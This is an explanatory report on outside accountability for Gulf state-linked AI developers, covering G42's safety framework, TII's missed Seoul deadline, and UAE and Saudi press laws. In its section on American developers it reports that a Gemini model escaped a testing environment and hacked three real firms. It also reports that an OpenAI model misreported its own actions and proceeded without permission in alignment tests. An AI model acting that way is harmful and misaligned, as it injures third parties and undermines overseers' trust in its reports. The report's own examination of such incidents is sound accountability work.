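# Outside Checks on State-Linked Gulf AI Developers, and What Their Safety Frameworks Are Worth Without Them

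## Who are the Gulf's state-linked AI developers, and what is external accountability?

G42, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and Humain are the best-known AI developers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The first three are based in Abu Dhabi, the emirate that leads the UAE in practice, and Humain is based in Riyadh. All four are state-linked, meaning a government, a sovereign fund or a member of a ruling family owns, funds or chairs them. G42 and TII have promised, in the same document as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to publish and follow a policy on the most severe risks of their models.

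Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer keeps its safety promises. In the United States and Europe, reporters, departing staff, courts, campaigners and independent testers do some of the checking, with mixed success. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, most of them have far less freedom to do so, and some of the work they would need to do is illegal. This alone does not mean that a Gulf developer's safety policy is worth less, because Western checks fail too, and American export officials impose conditions on some Gulf companies that American developers do not face.

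### The four developers

G42, founded in 2018, is a technology group with businesses in cloud computing, health and AI models. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and Microsoft, which took a minority stake in 2024. *Beyond Techwashing* (2024), a critical essay on Emirati industrial policy from the AI Now Institute, describes G42 as "an arm of the state". Inception, the G42 unit that builds models, released the Arabic language model Jais in August 2023. The strongest model G42 has put its name to is probably K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). MBZUAI (2026) reported in January that G42 had announced the model jointly with the university and the American chipmaker Cerebras.

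TII is a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government and the maker of the Falcon models. It is easily confused with G42, the other Abu Dhabi developer, and the AI Now Institute credits Falcon to G42. TII became known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, in September 2023. The largest model in the Falcon-H1 family, released in May 2025, has 34 billion.

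MBZUAI is a state university whose Institute of Foundation Models builds the K2 series. On 3 September 2026 it launched K2 Horizon, six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters, and released the training data, code and methods along with the weights (MBZUAI, 2026). Few developers publish so much. Because the weights are public, outsiders can test the models without asking permission.

Humain is the youngest of the four. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025, and the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns it. Much of its business is data centres and chips. Its ALLaM models are built for Arabic, and the version behind the chat application it released in August 2025 has 34 billion parameters.

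No public evidence shows that any of these developers has trained a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that equals or beats the most advanced ones. K2 Horizon may come nearest. MBZUAI's headline claim is that it is the largest fully open release in history, but a model can be very large and very open and still lag well behind the best systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A reasonable guess, not based on measurement, is that K2 Horizon trails those systems by a year or more, and that Jais, ALLaM and the Falcon models named above trail by longer. The question of outside checks is therefore partly about future models. A skipped safety test at TII would probably endanger nobody today, but the same lapse would matter a good deal more if one of these developers, with a state's money and a large supply of American chips, caught up.

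### What it takes to hold a developer to account

Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, his term for whoever receives the account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means openness or good behaviour. Accountability is external when the forum is outside the developer's control.

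Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens agrees with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The sanction can be mild, such as a minister having to explain a failure in front of television cameras. The body that finds the fault also doesn't have to punish it, so an audit office can expose waste and leave the rest to parliament. The choice of definition affects how much credit a Gulf developer gets. MBZUAI's open releases go a long way towards accountability if reporting and debate are enough, but under Bovens's definition they only provide information that others could use to hold it to account.

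In a hypothetical case, a developer's policy promises that staff will test each new model before release to see whether it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. The team falls behind schedule, and managers release the model on the planned date without the test. No harm follows, so nothing draws attention to the lapse.

External accountability starts with information. Outsiders may notice that a test result is missing from the developer's release report, or an employee may tell a newspaper. Then someone has to question the developer and persist if the answer is inadequate. A reporter with a second source can do this, as can a legislator who calls a hearing or a judge who orders the company to hand over its test records. Finally, the answer has to have consequences for the developer. A regulator might fine it, a large customer might delay a contract, or bad press might lead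 the company to run the test late.

If any part of external accountability is missing, the others lose most of their use. Even the strictest regulator cannot act on a skipped test that nobody has reported, and a developer can ignore a full newspaper account if it has nothing to fear from readers, customers or courts. Open weights help with one part, because an outside laboratory could download the model, run the biological test itself and publish the result. The laboratory would then know what the model can do, but not whether the developer kept its promise to test before release.

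If external accountability affects developers' conduct, it does so mostly before anything goes wrong. Bovens notes that actors who expect criticism from a forum adjust their conduct in advance. A manager who thinks a skipped test will probably reach the newspapers has a reason besides conscience to postpone the release. Outside checks could therefore make a written policy more informative to readers who never see inside the company.

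Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, the wider power to direct conduct through orders, money or rules, which need not involve any explaining. The distinction is central to the Gulf cases. Abu Dhabi's rulers can presumably stop a release at G42 or TII with a telephone call, and they might do so for good safety reasons. This gives them a great deal of control, perhaps more than any Western government has over its developers, but it doesn't give outsiders an account of what happened.

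*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova 2020) calls oversight by courts, legislatures and other state bodies "horizontal" and pressure from the media and civil society "diagonal". Elections, which it calls "vertical", affect a company only through the government that voters choose. According to the paper, journalists can reveal misconduct but cannot impose penalties, so diagonal checks depend on other institutions. The framework is about governments, but it applies fairly well to companies that are separate from the state. It needs more care with a state-linked developer, because the court or regulator that would act on a newspaper's story may answer to the same rulers as the developer.

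A country without elections may still have other checks on power, so each check needs its own examination. In data from Lührmann and colleagues covering 177 polities from 1900 to 2016, the three kinds of accountability tend to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. There are exceptions, and they cluster among countries with little accountability overall. In 2016, Iran scored relatively high on horizontal accountability for a country near the bottom of the scale, and Bangladesh had weak state oversight but a civil society close to the world average in strength.

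### The Seoul commitments

The promise that G42 and TII made is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, lists G42 and TII alongside nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI), two from South Korea (Samsung Electronics and Naver) and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). The UK government described having American, Chinese and Middle Eastern companies on one list as a world first. MBZUAI was not among the sixteen, and Humain did not yet exist.

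The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Under the commitments, a developer must set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It must also describe its safeguards and the steps it will take if a model crosses a threshold despite them. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the developer promises not to develop or deploy the model. G42 has since published such a framework.

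Of Bovens's three parts, the commitments are strongest on information. Signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other commitments, except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments are much weaker on questioning. A signatory must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in judging its risks and its adherence to its own framework, and a company could truthfully answer that they take no part. On consequences, the text contains no penalty and names nobody to impose one. Bovens allows for obligations that an actor takes on by choice, such as a voluntary audit, so the voluntary nature of the pledges is not in itself the problem. But anyone who wants to hold a signatory to account must rely on other sources of questions and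 consequences, such as the press and the courts.

The commitments apply only to frontier models. Read strictly, most of what G42 and TII promised about testing and thresholds therefore does not yet bind them, and an outsider who found an untested Falcon model would not have found a breach. Signatories also agreed to seek input, where appropriate, from their home government, meaning that of the country where they have their headquarters, when setting thresholds. They are to share details too sensitive to publish with that government or other trusted actors. For Mistral or Anthropic, the home government is at least a separate body, whatever its own interests. But TII belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so a confidential report from either to its home government would hardly count as external disclosure. Apart from home governments and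 the bodies they appoint, the commitments do not specify who counts as a trusted actor, and they do not require a Gulf developer to look for one elsewhere.

### How outsiders classify the two states

Both countries rank near the bottom of the standard indices of political freedom. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists the UAE and Saudi Arabia among 35 closed autocracies at the end of 2025. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basics such as freedom of expression and association. The classification is based on data from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that statistically combines judgements from scholars and other country experts. The report marks a country as borderline when the margin of error reaches into a neighbouring category, and it marks neither Gulf state this way.

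Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions and adds up the points. Its *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives a total of 18 out of 100 and its *Saudi Arabia* a total of 9, and it rates both countries "Not Free". The individual answers are more useful here than the totals because several of them correspond to a particular outside check.

| Question (0 to 4 points) | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
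|---|---|---|
| Free and independent media | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom for non-governmental organisations | 0 | 0 |
| Independent judiciary | 0 | 1 |
| Open and transparent government | 0 | 0 |
| Strong safeguards against official corruption | 2 | 1 |
| Freedom to speak without fear of surveillance or retribution | 1 | 1 |
| Freedom for trade unions | 1 | 0 |

These are expert judgements about countries, made without AI companies in mind. A low mark for the media in general does not establish what a technology reporter in Dubai could print about a model release. But the two methods agree closely on both states, so the result is unlikely to depend on one organisation's way of scoring.

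The UAE's constitution gives the highest authority to a council of the seven hereditary rulers, with a national council to advise, and provides for independent judges. Saudi Arabia's 1992 Basic Law of Governance establishes a monarchy under Islamic law, based on justice, consultation and equality, and also provides for an independent judiciary. Neither text provides for an elected head of government, so the official accounts and the outside ratings do not really conflict on that point. They do conflict on judicial independence, for which Freedom House gives the two states 0 and 1 out of 4.

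The Western standard of comparison is also shifting. Freedom House still rates the United States "Free", at 81 points, but its score fell by three points in a year. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years, and find that its legislature's hold on the executive weakened by a third during 2025. If American checks on power are loosening, the gap in external accountability between a developer in San Francisco and one in Abu Dhabi may be narrowing, although on these figures it remains very wide.

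These ratings compare what an outsider could find out, and what anyone could do about it, if a developer broke its safety promises. They don't show that people in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh keep their word less often. A safety engineer at TII may be just as careful as one at Anthropic, and may work for managers who take the Seoul promises more seriously.

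## What have the Gulf developers promised, and can anyone verify it?

Of the four Gulf developers, only G42 appears to have published a safety framework. It was released on 6 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, which the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline. Two non-profits helped draft it: METR, an American group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, a French group that rates how AI companies manage risk. The framework commits G42 to more outside auditing than any Western framework of its time, but outsiders have few ways to check what G42 has done under it.

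### What G42's framework contains

The framework has two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which G42 must strengthen its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), which compares company policies, quotes both. A model reaches the biological threshold if it would enable someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design a new weapon with far greater potential for damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks on computer systems in a way that could cause critical damage.

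G42's descriptions of its framework differ on whether it includes a third threshold, for autonomous operation. In the press release announcing the framework, G42 (2025) included autonomous decision-making among the risks with "clear capability thresholds". The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) likewise listed autonomous operations among the areas G42 would assess. But the summary on G42's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions, and METR counts just the biological and cyber thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all go further and cover models that could automate AI research.

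G42 chooses a model's safeguards according to how capable the model is. It has one four-level scale for preventing misuse of a deployed model and another for preventing theft of the model's weights.

| Level | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | Nothing beyond the usual; G42 may release the weights openly |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks; theft by a malicious person or group should be highly unlikely |
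| 3 | Red-teaming (testers try to make the model misbehave) and release in stages | Encryption and access that needs several people; should withstand thieves with a state's support |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | Maximum measures; should withstand thieves with a state's support |

The highest levels of G42's scales for misuse and theft are not clearly defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of twelve such documents, found that G42 defines its safeguards against misuse in detail for the first three levels but not for the fourth. The goals that METR quotes for preventing theft at levels 3 and 4 are almost the same, so an outsider would struggle to tell which level a given security system had met.

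If a model approaches a threshold, G42 promises to add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its release. METR counts G42 among the companies whose policies also set conditions for halting development. But when Stelling and colleagues scored each company's commitment to stop work if safeguards fall short, they gave G42 25% or less, compared with 50% for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

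G42's remaining promises concern oversight. A Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of G42 executives, oversees compliance and responds to incidents. The board and G42's senior leadership receive the results of the capability tests at least every six months. G42 also promised internal audits, an annual outside audit of its compliance with the framework, and an annual public transparency report. It would give more detailed information to the UAE government.

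G42 planned to put all this in place in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up the governance bodies and basic security, and define the dangerous abilities. Over the next six, it would start red-teaming and monitoring and apply the safeguards more widely. From the second year on, it would keep improving the system and work with outside organisations. Counting from publication, the first phase ended in August 2025 and the second in February 2026.

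### What outsiders can see

Two of these promises are easy to check, and G42 has kept them at least in form. It published the framework on time, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) followed eight months later, in October. The press release had said the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments". The 40-page report explains how G42 assesses risk, but it contains no assessment of a model.

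Most of the report is about committees and procedures. It describes an Executive Council, a Review Committee that can halt projects in extreme cases, a network of staff "ambassadors", an anonymous hotline and a plan with 23 initiatives. The Executive Council was evidently new. It had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much. The Frontier AI Governance Board no longer appears under that name, but a committee with the same duties appears under two slightly different names and is presumably the same body or its successor. The report doesn't explain the change, name the members or mention any decision they have made.

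G42 also does not report progress against the three phases, although the first should have finished two months earlier. It refers to a two-year roadmap and to initiatives "at different stages of execution", but does not give the stage of each, so readers cannot tell whether G42 is on schedule.

The most serious omission concerns the thresholds. The report never states that G42 tested a named model for biological or cyber abilities, and it gives no results from such tests. The closest passage says that work on benchmarks for misinformation and security-related prompts is still developing. The report does include figures on other subjects, such as the 92% of full-time employees who had completed basic training in AI risks and the 14 billion Arabic tokens (fragments of text) that a project for Emirati workers had added to Jais. By comparison, METR notes that OpenAI disclosed that its o1-preview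 and o1-mini models had reached its "medium" level of risk because they could help experts plan known biological threats.

There may be an innocent reason for the gap. G42's models are probably well short of both thresholds, and staff may have seen little point in publishing reassuring results. The six-monthly internal reports may well contain them. But publishing them would take only a sentence or two per model, and outsiders could then check the results for any model with public weights by running the same test.

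A lapse is also harder to notice when a developer doesn't routinely publish test results. Suppose G42 skipped a biological test before a release, like the developer in the hypothetical case above. If G42 normally published its results for each model, readers could see that one was missing and ask why. Because it doesn't, an untested model would look the same from outside as one that passed.

When G42 launched its framework, it also announced a tool that might have helped, the X-Risks Leaderboard. G42 described it as an open platform for measuring the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The October report does not mention it, although it includes a case study on two other G42 leaderboards, one that rates medical language models and one that rates Arabic writing. The omission is odd in a report on safety, but it doesn't prove that G42 abandoned the X-Risks Leaderboard.

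Outsiders can check some of the safeguards. Anyone with access to a G42 chatbot can ask it for dangerous help and see whether it refuses. If G42 publishes a model's weights, the framework implies that the company has placed the model at the lowest security level, and other laboratories can test whether it belongs there. But no sensible company would publish the details of its defences against theft, so the public has to rely on someone with inside access to check those.

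An external audit could supply that access, which makes it perhaps the most valuable promise in the framework. In an October 2025 report, G42 still wrote that it "will conduct annual external governance audits". The company promised more detail on the pages that follow, but they contain only general support for auditing, with no auditor, date or scope. G42 had not yet broken its promise, because the first annual audit, counting from the framework's publication, was not due until February 2026.

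Even if an audit took place on time, outsiders might not learn of it. G42's press release commits the company to annual external reviews but not to publishing the findings or naming the reviewer. The public record could look the same whether an audit found no problems, found serious lapses, or never happened. G42 plans to update its transparency report annually, so the second edition is due around October 2026. That is the first edition that could be expected to report a completed audit, and it would be much harder to excuse if it again described the audit as a future event.

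It is also unclear whether G42 has changed the framework since 2025. In May 2026 the G42 download page still offered the document and mentioned no revision. That is decent evidence that G42 had not announced a new version, but it doesn't rule out a change to the file behind the link. If the text has stayed the same, outsiders at least still have a fixed standard to judge G42 by, whereas some Western developers have loosened their own frameworks. Middle East AI News' later *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* is easy to mistake for news of a revision, but it concerns the location and authorised use of American chips, not model testing.

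### How the framework compares with Western ones

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the framework does not mention the practice, to 100%, if it meets the highest standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them (including setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

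The scores are low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach only 54%. The standard is deliberately demanding, so the ranking is more informative than the distance from 100%. G42 is third with 24%, ahead of every Western developer except Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
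|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

G42 owes its ranking to its governance score. It is within three points of the median in the other three areas, and with a median governance score it would have finished at about 20%, level with Google DeepMind. Its lead over most Western companies therefore comes almost entirely from promises about committees, audits and reporting.

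The highest individual marks follow the same pattern. G42 receives 90% for external audit, the best of the twelve companies, against 75% for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 10% for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year but limited them to checking whether it had followed its procedures. G42 also receives 90% for its governance board, because it was the only company that had formally set up a risk committee of managers. It receives 25% for internal audit, because it promised to check compliance with the policy but not whether the safeguards work. It receives 50% for telling the public about risks, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI receive 75%.

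One of G42's best marks deserves less weight than the same mark would for a Western company. Stelling and colleagues give G42 90% for sharing information with other companies and governments, partly because it promised the UAE government more detail than it gives the public. Anthropic receives the same mark, partly for promising to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protection. But the UAE government is not really independent of G42. Companies score well on this criterion by specifying what they will share and with whom, whether or not the recipient is independent of them.

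SaferAI also helped G42 draft the framework that it later scored using criteria from its own earlier work. The study discloses this help in two footnotes and gives the reasons for every score so that others can check them. The overlap matters even if everyone acted in good faith, because a drafter who knows what a good framework should contain will tend to include it. G42's third place is therefore probably somewhat flattering. Its modest results outside governance are easier to trust, because any bias would have raised them.

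The larger limitation, which applies to all twelve companies, is that the study measures what a framework commits a company to, so a company that ignores its promises can outscore one that behaves well and writes little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two explanations for why companies outside the group they treat as leading (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) score highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. These companies may have practices that the leaders could learn from, or they may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish. G42's 90% score for external audit fits both explanations, and a published audit would be good evidence for the first.

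The ranking is also a snapshot. The authors scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### TII, MBZUAI and Humain

TII made the same promise as G42 in Seoul and, as far as the available lists show, did not keep it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the companies' documents, includes TII among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. That copy of the list is out of date, because it also includes NVIDIA, which has since published one. But METR still had no framework from TII in December 2025, and neither did Stelling and colleagues, whose text covers events up to February 2026, a year after the deadline.

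The evidence that TII has not published the safety framework it promised is good but not conclusive. METR and SaferAI were looking for this kind of document from a named list of companies that had promised one. METR's list also includes near misses, such as IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI on devices, so it would probably have included a partial effort from TII. TII could still have published something obscure that both groups missed, or something since they looked. A count by people who helped write G42's framework raises a possible conflict of interest, but checking whether TII has published a document takes little judgement, and anyone could disprove the finding by producing one.

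The Seoul commitments on testing cover only frontier models, so TII might reply that it builds none and has little to write a framework about. But G42 has published a framework, even though its models are hardly more advanced than TII's.

Stelling and colleagues list five companies outside the Gulf that also missed the deadline: Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax in China. A missed deadline is about the easiest breach for outsiders to detect, since they need neither a leak nor access to the company. Mistral is based in a country with critical newspapers and independent courts, yet it missed the deadline just as TII did. With no penalty attached, detection was apparently not enough to make either company keep its promise.

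Much less is known about MBZUAI and Humain. Neither appears on METR's lists or in SaferAI's study, so it is fair to conclude that neither has a framework that the main trackers recognise. But neither developer signed the Seoul commitments, which would have required a framework, so METR and SaferAI had less reason to look for one. Either developer could have a policy under another name, on its website or kept internal. Establishing that they have no policy on severe risks at all would require searching their own publications and probably getting an answer from them.

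MBZUAI founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi with G42 and Microsoft. G42 describes the foundation as independent of its founders. Its purpose is research and better practice across the industry, so it does not commit MBZUAI to test its own models or to hold any of them back. Outsiders can inspect the K2 models closely, but MBZUAI has made no known promise to check them against.

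G42 announced K2 Think V2 jointly with MBZUAI, which has no safety framework that anyone has listed. It is unclear from G42's press release and the online summary of its own framework whether a model made with MBZUAI has to pass G42's tests. If it does, an outsider could reasonably ask G42 for the results. If it doesn't, the strongest model to carry G42's name may fall outside the only safety framework that a Gulf developer is known to have published.

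## What can journalists find out about each kind of developer?

A reporter is the outsider most likely to ask G42 that question and to publish a refusal to answer it. Reporters usually begin with a source or a document and look for a second one to confirm it. Before publishing, they send the company the main claims and ask for comment. The company can confirm the claims, deny them or decline to comment, and readers can see which it did. After publication, the company may admit more or change its conduct if it fears the reaction of its customers, staff, investors or regulators.

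### Three stories about American developers

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees to sign. According to a passage of her report reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she had seen the terms, which banned them from criticising the company for life. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose the shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach, so former employees could not safely describe it, and the document itself was especially valuable to a reporter.

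OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in a public statement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox published a follow-up, and OpenAI promised to leave vested shares alone and to release former employees from the ban. A contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cited Bloomberg's confirmation of the promise but noted that OpenAI had not said it was releasing every former employee. Anyone still under the ban could not disclose that they were.

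The second case took longer to surface. In May 2026 Irregular, a security company, was testing the hacking skills of one of Google's Gemini models when it got into the systems of three real companies. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's report, explains that Irregular had accidentally left internet access open and that the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model guessed passwords to enter one company's service and used login details from public online repositories to enter the other two. According to Google, the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

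Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Google disclosed them publicly on 18 September, after the Journal asked about them that week. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents in tests involving Irregular, and OpenAI had separately reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs not to disclose a security lapse.

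Google argued that the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. It had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Moon (2026) reported in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* that Google also said the testing process had changed, though that could have happened before the Journal called. The newspaper may not have made the tests safer, but it ended Google's control over whether the public would know and let other people dispute Google's judgement. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real attacks.

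The Journal's report of 28 September 2026 on GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of what the press can expose, because it was not purely a leak. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, discussed the decision with the newspaper on the record. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult work and keeping it from doing things nobody had authorised.

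OpenAI had caught these faults itself, and reporters might never have found them otherwise. But if OpenAI releases the model, anyone who has read the story can ask whether the model still misreports its actions. G42's transparency report contains no such results, so reporters have much less to ask about.

### What the law allows in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

A reporter in Dubai who tried to do the same work could break several criminal laws. Suppose an engineer at G42 sends her an internal schedule showing that a model was released without its biological test. She could face prison under the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021), or cybercrime law. The UAE government's *Regulation of Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) adds fines under a separate media law of 2023. The penalties below for Article 52 of the cybercrime law, which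 covers false news, come from Chambers' *Navigating UAE's Cyber Law*, a legal guide. A dirham (AED) is worth about 27 US cents.

| Provision | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime law, Article 7 | Obtaining, leaking or publishing confidential government data | At least 7 years and AED 500,000 to 3 million |
| Cybercrime law, Article 8 | Obtaining, leaking or publishing a company's confidential data | At least 5 years and AED 500,000 to 3 million |
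| Cybercrime law, Article 22 | Passing on unauthorised information that would harm the state's interests or reputation | Prison; the article sets no length |
| Cybercrime law, Article 25 | Publishing in order to mock or damage the reputation of the state, its institutions or its public figures | Up to 5 years and up to AED 500,000 |
| Cybercrime law, Article 52 | Spreading false or misleading news that contradicts official news or harms the public interest | At least 1 year and AED 100,000; at least 2 years and AED 200,000 in serious cases |
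| Media law fines | Disrespecting the state's institutions or policies | AED 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Media law fines | Publishing false news | AED 10,000 to 100,000 |

Article 8 fits the engineer's leak most closely. It covers both the person who leaks the data and anyone who acquires or possesses it without permission, so the reporter could face the same five-year minimum as her source. Its wording makes no exception for leaks that are accurate or in the public interest. If the schedule came from TII, a government body, prosecutors could try Article 7, which carries a seven-year minimum. American companies can also punish leaks, as OpenAI's exit agreement showed, but under that agreement former employees risked losing money, and Piper had no obligations.

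A story that needs no leak, such as one on TII's apparently missed Seoul deadline, also carries some risk, because a prosecutor could argue that a Dubai newspaper printed it to damage a state institution's reputation. The fines under the media law also suggest this risk, since the maximum for disrespecting state policy is five times the maximum for publishing false news.

The UAE's media law took effect on 1 December 2023, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Media Law and Advertising Standards in the UAE* (2025). It also applies in free zones, the business districts with their own company rules, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Practical insights into UAE Federal Decree Law No. 55/2023*, so foreign media cannot avoid it by setting up in one. Their offices need licences under the UAE government's *Cabinet Resolution of 2024 Regarding the Executive Regulation* (2024), and their correspondents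 need permits.

The penalty for working without a correspondent's permit is small, at up to three written warnings and then a fine of AED 1,000. Losing access to the country is probably a bigger worry. Women Journalists Without Chains' *Suffocating Space for Independent Media* warns that journalists who criticize the authorities may be unable to enter without risking arrest or a fine once inside.

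It is hard to predict how often prosecutors would use these laws against a story about AI testing. They do pursue critics of the state. In 2025 a UAE court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026). A technical story about a skipped test is very different from organised dissent, and an editor might well publish it without being prosecuted. But an editor who guesses wrong faces years in prison, so many would presumably drop the story.

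In Saudi Arabia, prosecutors frequently charge journalists and ordinary citizens under the vague provisions of the 2007 Anti-Cybercrime Law, according to ALQST's *The state of press freedom in Saudi Arabia*. They also use counter-terrorism law. Freedom House cites punishments including a 23-year sentence for the cartoonist Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a 10-year sentence for the British citizen Ahmed al-Doush, and the June 2025 execution of the journalist Turki al-Jasser on treason and terrorism charges.

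None of these three cases involved a company's products, but people can also be investigated for complaining about a state company. In May 2026, according to the CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, the authorities referred several Saudis for investigation over online posts. The posts had criticised a state-owned company for choosing foreigners over Saudis for senior jobs. The media regulator said it had questioned 49 people about 68 alleged violations. Humain is also state-owned, and a report that its managers had ignored a safety test would be a more serious accusation than unfair hiring.

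Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* ranks 180 countries by press freedom. It places France 25th and the United States 64th. State Media Monitor's *UAE* and its companion page on Saudi Arabia report that the UAE ranked 158th and Saudi Arabia 176th. Saudi Arabia fell 14 places, partly because of al-Jasser's execution. The United States fell seven places and the UAE rose six, from its lowest score on record, narrowing the gap between them from 107 places to 94. The UAE's rise does not seem to reflect greater tolerance of criticism, because Reporters Without Borders also found that repression there intensified in 2026 during the war in Iran.

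### Who owns the local press

Even without these laws, a local newspaper would have trouble investigating G42, because the same family and state are behind both. State Media Monitor classifies all seven of the main Emirati outlets and groups it covers as state-controlled or state-managed. One of them, the official news agency WAM, has belonged since January 2026 to the National Media Authority, which also licenses and monitors the rest of the media.

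The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper that regularly covers G42, belongs to International Media Investments (IMI). State Media Monitor traces IMI's ownership to Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE and a brother of G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon. IMI also took full control of Sky News Arabia in 2026, when the British broadcaster Sky gave up its half of the channel and kept only a brand licence. Until then, Sky had been a foreign shareholder and had provided a formal barrier between the owners and the newsroom.

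Family ownership has not kept every accusation against G42 out of print. When an American congressman accused G42 of ties to China's military, The National published *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses unfounded and irresponsible report on alleged China ties* (2024). The article favoured G42's reply, but it also reported the congressman's allegations about the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and the newspaper itself contacted G42. However, the accusation came from Washington, and it would be much more surprising if The National had uncovered it.

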